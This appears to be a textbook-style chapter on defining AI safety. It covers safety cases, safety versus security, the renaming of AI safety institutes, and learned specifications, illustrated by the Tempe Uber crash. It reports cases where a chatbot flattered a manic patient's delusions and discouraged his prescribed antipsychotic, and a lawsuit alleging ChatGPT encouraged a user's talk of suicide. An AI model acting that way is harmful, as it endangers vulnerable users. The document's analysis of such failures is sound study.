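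Supporters of a wide scope reply that the narrow one suited machines that could do only physical damage. A chatbot or a benefits program can ruin someone's life without doing any. The history of social media supports their view. Fearnley and colleagues describe how existing rules were written for static websites, so regulators had to rethink online safety once evidence of depression, eating disorders and self-harm among young users accumulated. Supporters of a narrow scope can answer that other fields, such as discrimination law, already deal with many of these harms. That seems right for hiring software but less so for chatbots that distress their users.

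*Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that many people also use "AI safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophe. Their chief concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct a powerful AI system. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares a White House blueprint based on civil rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill, and concludes that a model could be safe under one and not the other. This supports the committee's complaint about vague definitions. But a loss of control that killed people would endanger human life, the first item on the 1998 list, so the disagreement about catastrophes is mostly about whether anyone can estimate their probability.

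### Borrowed vocabulary

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. They write mainly about military systems. In the procedure they describe, society first decides, through its representatives and regulators, how much risk to tolerate from a technology. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that threshold. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Many industries use *safety integrity levels*, the highest of which allows a protective function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

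A *safety case* belongs to the second step. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for a framework in which the safety case helps set the target, when its purpose is to show that the system meets a target set beforehand. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because these claims include no number and no definition of catastrophe. An official who reads "safety case" may assume that the system meets the usual military standard and approve it, which would lower the threshold without any public decision to do so.

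Developers can reply that the traditional methods need a stated use and preferably some record of failures. A general-purpose model has no single use, and there can be no record of a catastrophe that has never happened, so provisional tests are better than none. NIST acknowledges a related problem, that a risk management framework may not yet be applicable where people have not decided what risk they will tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that safety in general does not exist. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design for specific conditions, and governments could likewise assess a model separately for each use. This argument is convincing for a targeting system but harder to apply to a public chatbot, whose users decide what to do with it. The two critics' objection to the vocabulary seems right in either case, because a company can run provisional tests without calling the result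 a safety case.

Their criticism also bears on prEN 18228, which includes much of the traditional method, such as hazard identification and risk estimation, but lets the company being assessed set the threshold. The criticism does not rule out a longer list of harms, however. Fearnley and colleagues would keep the engineering methods and add psychological harm, but exclude harms to society as a whole. They count any emotional or mental suffering, even frustration, as psychological harm, but call a system unsafe only if the risk of such suffering is unacceptable.

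### A chatbot and a manic patient

A case from England shows why the definition's scope matters. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after about a week of abnormal behaviour. He had slept for about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The episode began after he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. During the episode he had long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and he later gave the doctors a transcript.

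The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as sleeping and not leaving his job without a plan. But it mostly affirmed his beliefs, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused olanzapine at first and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and he recovered over the following weeks. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken beforehand the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative.

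This case is not a safety failure under the National Academies definition, because the man suffered no physical injury and the committee did not focus on chatbots. The 1998 wording can cover it if "health" includes mental health. A manic patient who refuses treatment is in a dangerous state even if he later recovers, but someone would have to show that the chatbot helped cause or prolong that state. The draft European standard and the proposal by Fearnley and colleagues both cover the harm, but whether it counts as a safety failure depends on whether the risk was acceptable. The definition by Chang and colleagues is the easiest to apply. Flattering a delusion and discouraging treatment is hardly ethical or reliable, so the replies themselves are a failure whatever happened to the patient.

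The narrow and wide definitions differ less when a case ends in physical injury. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that he was a sacred figure and encouraged him when he talked of ending his life. He survived an overdose, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). OpenAI says it trains its models to direct such users to real-world help. An overdose is physical harm under either definition, so the dispute is about what caused it.

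The AI Act could treat either case as a serious incident if the chatbot "directly or indirectly" led to serious harm to health. The reporting duty in Article 73 probably wouldn't apply, because it covers high-risk systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks report under Article 55(1)(c) instead.

### What an engineer would have to measure

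A safety engineer could start with a *bow-tie diagram*, a method that Fearnley and colleagues demonstrate on abusive chatbot output. The dangerous event, here a reply that affirms a delusion, goes in the middle. Its possible causes go on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards in between. The engineer then needs numbers for each part.

Vulnerable users are hard to count when they are rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 7 in every 10,000 users are affected and a detector is right 99% of the time for both affected and unaffected people, it will flag about 7 affected users and 100 others for every 10,000 it checks.

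Another is how often the model responds badly. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated model responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure bad responses.

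A conversation can also be harmful when each reply looks harmless on its own. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who gradually became psychotic. Four models never recognised the problem. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated it as a clinical problem from day 21, but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 did both on day 3, which the researchers consider premature. An engineer would therefore have to count false alarms as well as missed cases. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance and did not respond to the models' replies, the experiment measures how models behave but not whether they make anyone worse.

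That effect on users is the hardest thing to measure. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, according to their notes. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 patients and to set off new ones in only three. The true number could be higher, because the search could find only cases where a clinician had written about the chatbot. Bergson and colleagues also stress that their design cannot establish causation. People who are becoming psychotic may simply talk to chatbots more.

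To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow similar patients over time, collect their chat logs, and compare those who received affirming replies with those who did not. *AI Psychosis* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that replies matter. It scored the delusion-related language in conversations, which is only a proxy for illness, and found that this language escalated much less when the chatbot adapted its replies to the user's current score.

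Someone would also have to set a tolerable level of extra illness. OpenAI reported its estimates and improvements without naming one.

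## How safety differs from information security

Information security protects data and computer systems from people who want to steal, alter or block them. An information-security team could have inspected the chatbot that flattered the manic patient in England and found nothing wrong, because nobody had attacked it or stolen his transcript.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually divide information security into three goals. *Confidentiality* means only authorised people and programs can see restricted information. *Integrity* means nobody changes data without authorisation or interferes with a system's intended work. *Availability* means authorised users can reach data and systems when they need them.

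A diagnostic model trained on a hospital's patient records could fail on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It breaches confidentiality if an outsider can tell from its answers that a certain person's record was in the training data, because this reveals that the person was a patient. Neural networks often memorise their training data, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks can recover large chunks of it word for word, even from commercial chatbots. An attacker could also damage the model's integrity by slipping false records into the training data, or its availability by flooding the server with requests so that doctors cannot get a diagnosis.

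Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three researchers at Ohio State University, use three more terms in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. An *asset* is something of value, such as the patient records, the model or the diagnoses it provides. An *adversary* is someone who deliberately tries to steal, damage or misuse the asset. A *vulnerability* is a weakness the adversary can exploit. The Waymo collisions in Phoenix involved a weakness in the software but no adversary. If someone had towed the pickup at that angle to cause a crash, the same weakness would have been a vulnerability.

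### A checksum and a keyed code

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a line that sometimes garbles what she sends, so she adds a *checksum*, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation on the message he receives.

Suppose the message is "pay 100" and the checksum is the sum of the digits, which is 1. If noise turns 100 into 700, Bob gets a sum of 7 and knows something has gone wrong. Real networks use better checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). With a 32-bit CRC, about one in 4 billion randomly scrambled messages passes the check.

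If Eve, who is expecting the payment, can alter the message in transit, she can change 100 to 700 and the checksum from 1 to 7 without Bob noticing. A CRC would not stop her either. Anyone can compute one, so her forgery would always pass the check.

Alice can stop Eve with a *message authentication code* (MAC), which she computes from the message $m$ and a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob know:

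$$S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k).$$

Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot compute the matching code. If the code is 128 bits long and the method is sound, a guess has a $2^{-128}$ chance of being right. The code protects only the integrity of the message. Eve can still read the message unless Alice also encrypts it, and she can make it unavailable by cutting the line.

### What each field protects, and from what

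Qi and colleagues contrast AI safety with AI security in four respects, starting with what each protects. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, whereas security work protects the system from attackers. Both kinds of failure often occur in one chain of events. If a hacker takes control of a car and it hits a pedestrian, the takeover is a security failure and the injury is a safety failure.

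Researchers disagree about *jailbreaks* partly because of this difference. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, such as how to make a bomb. Critics say the resulting instructions are too naive to be useful in practice, so jailbreaks pose little danger. From a security perspective, a jailbreak is a failure even if it does no harm, because it breaks a property the developer meant to protect. Qi and colleagues think researchers should study such failures before they become dangerous, since the potential harm is likely to grow with the models' abilities. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which strengthens this argument.

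A second difference is that safety researchers mostly study accidents, while security researchers mostly study deliberate attacks. Funding bodies have followed the same division. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on defence against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded such research under a separate programme.

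A measure can work well against accidents and badly against attacks. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests reduces the harm from ordinary use, but attackers get around it easily. Qi and colleagues argue that this training should be assessed separately for accidents and for attacks, in response to people who conclude that it is worthless. They cite a 2019 study of image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had already defeated still helped the classifiers cope with ordinary image corruption.

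It can be hard to say whether somebody is an adversary. Many people send provocative messages to a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, and some get it to behave badly. Qi and colleagues count the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, among these unclear cases.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The third contrast is mathematical. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, let $x$ be an input and $y$ the right answer, and let $\ell$ be the loss. When researchers treat safety as a statistical problem, they look for

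$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the *natural distribution*, meaning how often each input comes up in ordinary use. Nobody can compute this average exactly, since $D$ is usually unknown. As Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, developers estimate it from test examples that they kept out of training.

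Against an attacker who can alter the inputs, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

$\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, such as changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice. For each input, the attacker chooses the change that does the most damage, and the developer tries to find a model that keeps that damage small. If the attacker can submit any input, only the worst input matters, not the average over inputs.

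Reducing a model's average loss may not reduce the loss an attacker can cause. Suppose a model receives a million different inputs, all equally likely, and makes a dangerous error on 1,000 of them. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.001. Engineers then fix 999 of the 1,000 errors. The average loss falls a thousandfold, to 0.000001, but an attacker who submits the one input that still triggers an error causes a loss of 1, as before.

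At 10,000 inputs a day, a fault that affects one input in a million appears by chance about once every 100 days. An attacker who has found the fault can trigger it at will, and even one attack an hour would be 2,400 times the chance rate. Qi and colleagues use the one-in-a-million case to argue that records of past accidents are a poor guide to future attacks. Waymo, for instance, rated the risk of its Phoenix collisions as low partly because the towing arrangement was exceptionally rare. That rarity is a good reason to expect few such accidents, but it does not limit how often someone could stage one.

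The engineers' repairs make the attacker's search harder. With 1,000 faulty inputs in a million, someone who tries inputs at random needs about 1,000 attempts to find one. With a single faulty input, the search takes about 500,000 attempts on average, or 50 days if the attacker can submit 10,000 a day. The protection is weaker when attackers have their own copy of the model, because they can search as fast as their computers allow and use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. Once someone publishes the faulty input, other attackers can use it without searching.

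Safety analysis can also consider the worst case, as reachability analysis (described above) does when it takes a maximum over disturbances such as gusts of wind. But the wind does not change when engineers improve a car, whereas attackers study each new defence and look for a way around it, perhaps with a method not included in $\Delta$. Security researchers therefore tend to dismiss a defence after a single successful attack, but a safety measure that prevents nine accidents in ten is still valuable.

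### Rules and liability

Governments also regulate safety and security separately. In aviation, safety rules set standards for aircraft and operating procedures, while security rules cover passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. The work requires different experts and budgets. Rules for one do not guarantee the other. American medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement.

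Countries can share safety methods more freely than security methods. American officials considering whether to help other countries look after nuclear material and weapons often found it easier to share safety technology, because details of their security could expose weaknesses at home. They also had to define their terms carefully to avoid misunderstandings, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). Qi and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings in negotiations about AI.

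Liability may also depend on whether there was an attack. If a company releases a model without guardrails and the model's failure injures someone, an American court could hold the company liable. If the company followed best practice on guardrails and a user deliberately bypassed them, the court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled standard for preventing such attacks. Qi and colleagues describe this area of law as murky. If courts accept these arguments, developers will face less liability for weaknesses that only attackers exploit, and will have little reason to want a standard.

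### Single runs and comparisons between runs

Computer scientists can state part of the difference exactly. A recording of one run is enough to prove that a car has crashed, so "the car never crashes" is a safety property in the formal sense introduced earlier. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) showed in *Hyperproperties* that one run is often not enough to prove a violation of secrecy. Their main example is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users can observe.

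Suppose a program receives a secret bit and prints a public one. In a recorded run, the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. The recording would be the same whether the program always prints 1, which reveals nothing about the secret, or prints the secret itself. Telling which program it is requires comparing this run with one in which the secret is 0.

For a system whose inputs fully determine its behaviour, Clarkson and Schneider define noninterference as a condition on $T$, the set of all runs the system can produce. In simplified notation, it is

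$$\forall t \in T\;\; \exists t' \in T:\;\; \mathrm{secret}(t') = \varnothing \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{public}(t') = \mathrm{public}(t).$$

For every run $t$, there must be another run $t'$ that has no secret inputs but looks the same to the public. Whether $t$ is acceptable therefore depends on which other runs exist. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*.

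A single answer from the hospital's model rarely proves that the model reveals whether a patient's record was in its training data. A researcher would have to make the same kind of comparison, between this model's answers and those of a model trained without that record.

The difference also affects how engineers develop a system. They often start with a loose specification that permits many behaviours and then narrow it. If no permitted run contains a collision, narrowing cannot introduce one, but it can destroy secrecy. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a specification lets a program output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the specification meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A programmer could then write a version that always outputs the secret bit, which the specification permits even though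 it leaks the secret on every run.

This formal distinction does not match the division between the two professions. *Access control*, which requires every operation to be within the rights of the user who requested it, is a central part of security, yet a single run in which an unauthorised user opens a file proves a violation. Availability can fall on either side. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under a second is a condition on single runs, but requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is not, because a very slow run is acceptable if such runs are rare.

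Some safety requirements also concern the whole set of a system's possible runs. For example, one crash does not show that the probability of crashing is above a limit of 0.1%. Noninterference, a security requirement, says that a program's public outputs must not depend on secret inputs. A rule that a hiring program must ignore an applicant's sex has much the same form, with sex in place of the secret. People who define AI safety broadly would count a violation of this rule as a safety failure.

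### Safe but insecure, secure but unsafe

Lin and colleagues give an example of each mismatch. A driverless car may be safe under normal conditions even though hackers can take control of it remotely. A medical system may protect its data from theft and still endanger patients because it is biased, which better encryption would not fix. For instance, it might miss skin cancer in people with dark skin because it was trained mostly on photographs of light skin.

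The car is a less clear example than the medical system. If the "defined conditions" in the 1998 definition include hackers, the car is not safe. A manufacturer could exclude hackers from those conditions, but a car with an internet connection will probably encounter them eventually, just as a car in Texas will eventually encounter floodwater.

Work on safety can set back security, and vice versa. *Adversarial training*, which means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Publishing how a model works helps engineers find its faults, but it also helps attackers. An emergency shutdown mechanism makes a system safer, but it is also a vulnerability if outsiders can trigger or disable it.

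Organisations may also neglect either safety or security. Qi and colleagues counted words in a 2023 report on Meta's Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. A word count is crude evidence, but it fits their observation that such reports seldom discuss attacks systematically. They also warn that someone who cares only about determined attackers may reject an inexpensive measure that would have prevented many accidents.

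### Where to draw the boundary

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Mohseni and colleagues report that engineering guidelines make a similar distinction between hazards from natural disturbances and hazards from adversaries, though machine-learning researchers often use "safety" loosely for both. The first of Qi and colleagues' contrasts suggests a different boundary, based on whether the risk is to the outside world or to the system and its data. The two boundaries classify simple cases the same way, but not all cases.

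| Case | Boundary by intent | Boundary by what is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A car mispredicts a towed pickup and hits it | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Security |
| A fraudster asks a chatbot for scam letters and it writes them | Security | Safety |
| A clerk deletes a hospital's training data by mistake | Safety | Security |

The fraudster has not broken into anything or disabled a guardrail, and the harm falls on people outside the system, not on the system itself. Qi and colleagues count refusing requests for disinformation as a safety problem, whereas Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security problem. The clerk's mistake is the reverse case, because the data are lost although nobody meant any harm. Qi and colleagues do not apply the second boundary strictly here, since they describe security as protection from malicious actors.

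Using intent to separate safety from security also leaves unclear whose intention counts. Lin and colleagues define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, yet they call the crash of a hijacked car a safety failure. The hijacker intended the crash, so the definition fits only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer or the owner. Their boundary still helps engineers choose methods, because they need to know whether they are dealing with noise or an adversary.

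Other researchers use safety as the broader term. Hendrycks and other colleagues placed many security problems under safety in a 2021 survey. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines safety partly as AI not "being used for nefarious purposes". The 2026 edition covers cyber misuse and reliability failures, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). By contrast, some security specialists treat AI safety as part of AI security. Qi and colleagues give the example of Joseph Thacker, who wrote about the confusion of terms in 2023.

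Safety and security each include cases that the other does not. The 1998 definition gives some support to treating security as part of safety. It does not mention causes, so a car that hackers can drive into a crowd violates it just as much as a car with a bad prediction model. But stealing a company's model or reading someone's private messages can be a serious security failure even if it endangers no one's life, health or property. Treating safety as part of security is not convincing either, because security would then have to include collisions like those in Phoenix, which involved no adversary and no loss of data.

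Qi and colleagues want rules to name both safety and security explicitly as goals, however the two are defined. Otherwise, academics might call for "AI safety" laws, assuming the term includes security, and officials who are used to separating the two might leave security out.

### The renaming of the safety institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Its stated aim, according to eWeek, was to "explore all the risks". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists concerns including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a new team to work on criminal misuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its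 work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, objects that every harm on the government's list has a clear perpetrator. An AI system that controls a water supply or an electricity grid could malfunction and do great damage without any perpetrator. The center compares the new focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it is safe.

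This is a fair criticism of the announcement but probably not of the institute's remit. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The institute's new name therefore covers some risks that Lin and colleagues would assign to safety.

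Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is more worried about the quality of the assessments than about the choice of topics. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025) warns that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear models for military use before they are ready. She wants the evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The press release about the institute's new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

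On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would meet national security standards. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

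Observers also disagreed about how much the American change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed it as a new name for the same core mission. A month later, in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. In December 2025 the international network of such institutes also removed "safety" from its name. Its new name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

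The American center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Other changes may matter more. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the center has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders can no longer use them to judge whether its work has changed.

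## Requirements that are given by data and rewards

Before writing a program to prevent a hazard, engineers usually write a safety requirement and a specification. If the hazard is a passenger falling out of a moving train, the requirement is that the doors stay locked while the train moves. The specification makes this exact by having the door controller ignore the "open" button whenever the measured speed is above 3 km/h. The code then does little more than compare two numbers.

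Engineers test each of these against the one before. In *verification* they check the product against its specification, for instance by feeding the code speeds of 2.9 and 3.1 km/h. In *validation* they check whether doors built this way serve their purpose. They may discover that the speed sensor reads zero when the wheels slide on ice, or that locked doors trap people in a fire. The National Academies committee describes a similar sequence, from hazard analysis to validation, as the basic procedure for most safety-critical systems.

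### Examples in place of a specification

The first steps of the same procedure work for a car that must not hit pedestrians. The car has to brake for people in its path, so the camera software has to report every pedestrian within, say, 50 m. To write that code, someone would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which nobody can do. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible versions, and pedestrians wear raincoats, use wheelchairs and stand half hidden behind parked vans.

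Developers instead collect photographs, pay people to mark the pedestrians, and train a model on the marked photographs. The National Academies committee concludes that the training examples are the specification of a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two examples should get a response between theirs. This seems reasonable for a pedestrian who is taller than one in the data and shorter than another, but it is much less clear what it means for someone pushing a bicycle, who falls between the examples of pedestrians and cyclists.

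Without a written description of a pedestrian, engineers can only test the model by comparing its answers with more labelled photographs. If these come from the same source as the training data, they have the same gaps. The committee therefore wants a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. It also wants designers to write a catalogue of driving scenarios that specifies how much data to collect for each one and how the data must vary. This restores part of the old procedure, since a reviewer can notice that the catalogue has no crossings at night, but only if the reviewer thinks of them.

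Some properties of a learned component can still be written as formulas. One is robustness, which the textbook chapter *Safety* expresses as

$$d(x,x') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the model $f$ must give the same answer for both. Engineers can test this specification, but a model that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture satisfies it. A useful model cannot satisfy it everywhere, because some pictures that it labels "pedestrian" are almost identical to others that it does not.

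### Loss and harm

During training, the loss function determines how much each error counts. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, objects that the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ usually measures the distance between the model's prediction $f(x)$ and the label $y$, rather than loss of life or health. A model can therefore reduce its training loss without reducing harm to people.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for melanoma and 100 of them have it. Suppose also that a missed cancer counts as 1,000 units of harm and an unnecessary biopsy as 5.

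| Classifier | Missed cancers | False alarms | Error rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 1% | 40,300 |
| B | 5 | 495 | 5% | 7,475 |

Classifier A makes a fifth as many errors as B but does more than five times the harm, because so many of its errors are missed cancers. A program that told everyone they were healthy would also have an error rate of 1%. The units of harm are invented, but B does less harm as long as a missed cancer is more than about 12.4 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy ($435/35$).

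Developers can correct for this if they know the costs. If the model gives a patient a probability $p$ of cancer, sending them home costs $1{,}000p$ on average and a biopsy costs $5(1-p)$. The clinic should therefore order a biopsy whenever $p$ is above $5/1{,}005$, or about 0.5%. Minimising the number of errors would put the threshold at 50%. The National Academies committee recommends such *cost-sensitive* methods to get much lower error rates in the scenarios where errors do severe harm. They work only if the probabilities are accurate and someone is willing to assign a cost to a missed cancer.

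Varshney also points out that the harm to people from an error can depend on the input as well as the label, so the loss needs the form $\ell(x, f(x), y)$. For example, overlooking a pedestrian 10 m ahead is more dangerous than overlooking one on the far pavement, though both are the same error about the same label. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that a car or a surgical robot can bring about so many different outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them, let alone ask people how bad each would be. Cost-sensitive training therefore suits the clinic but only partly solves the problem for the car.

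### Wrong labels and misleading cues

People who label photographs sometimes leave out a box, draw it in the wrong place or give it the wrong name, and the National Academies committee warns that any of these mistakes can make the model worse. Test scores can also fail to show the damage. Suppose the test photographs show 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 200, mostly people in dark clothes at night. A detector that finds all 10,000 is marked as having 200 false alarms, while one that learned from the same annotators and misses the same 200 gets a perfect score. Random mistakes do less harm because they partly cancel out in a large data set.

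Correct labels can also mislead a system. The committee mentions one for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It names no source, but Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect in 2016 by choosing training photographs of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves stood on snow.

If 95% of the bear photographs and 5% of the dog photographs show snow, a model that relies only on snow is right 95% of the time. It does equally well on test photographs from the same source, but it labels every bear photographed without snow as a dog. The examples don't rule out such a model, since "has snow" fits them nearly as well as "is a bear". Engineers can look for such *spurious cues* by altering the background, for example by pasting the bear onto grass, and checking whether the answer changes. But they must first suspect the background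 or have a way to see which parts of the picture the model used.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving, approached at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its software detected Herzberg but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

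| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
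| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. It instead assumed a typical goal for the new label, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane.

The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. According to the final NTSB report, it could still use the pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross there, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. Fortune (2019) had reported during the investigation, with less qualification, that the design took no account of jaywalkers.

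At first, the car had plenty of room to stop. It was 74 m from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go, and at the 7 m/s² of braking that its software allowed, it needed about 29 m to stop, plus some distance for the brakes to build up. When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 m left and needed about 27 m, so it had left the feasible set. The software then held back the brakes for one more second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

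The automated system reported no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

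The crash is therefore poor evidence that learned components are dangerous by themselves, because the rules about goals and histories were design decisions that could have done the same damage wherever the labels came from. But it does show how little an accuracy score can reveal about safety. The score would count each wrong label as one error, but would not reflect that every change of label also erased the evidence that she was moving across the road.

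### Rewards that leave something out

In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the specification. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), is the first well-known list of the resulting problems. One is the *side effect*. For example, a robot that has to move a box across a room might knock over a vase in its way.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 for every step. The direct route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase, and a detour around it takes 14. The direct route scores 9 and the detour 8.6, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase to gain 0.4 points, however valuable the vase is. A penalty of more than 0.4 for breaking vases would protect the vase but not a laptop on the floor. The designers could penalise every change to the room, but that would also penalise moving the box.

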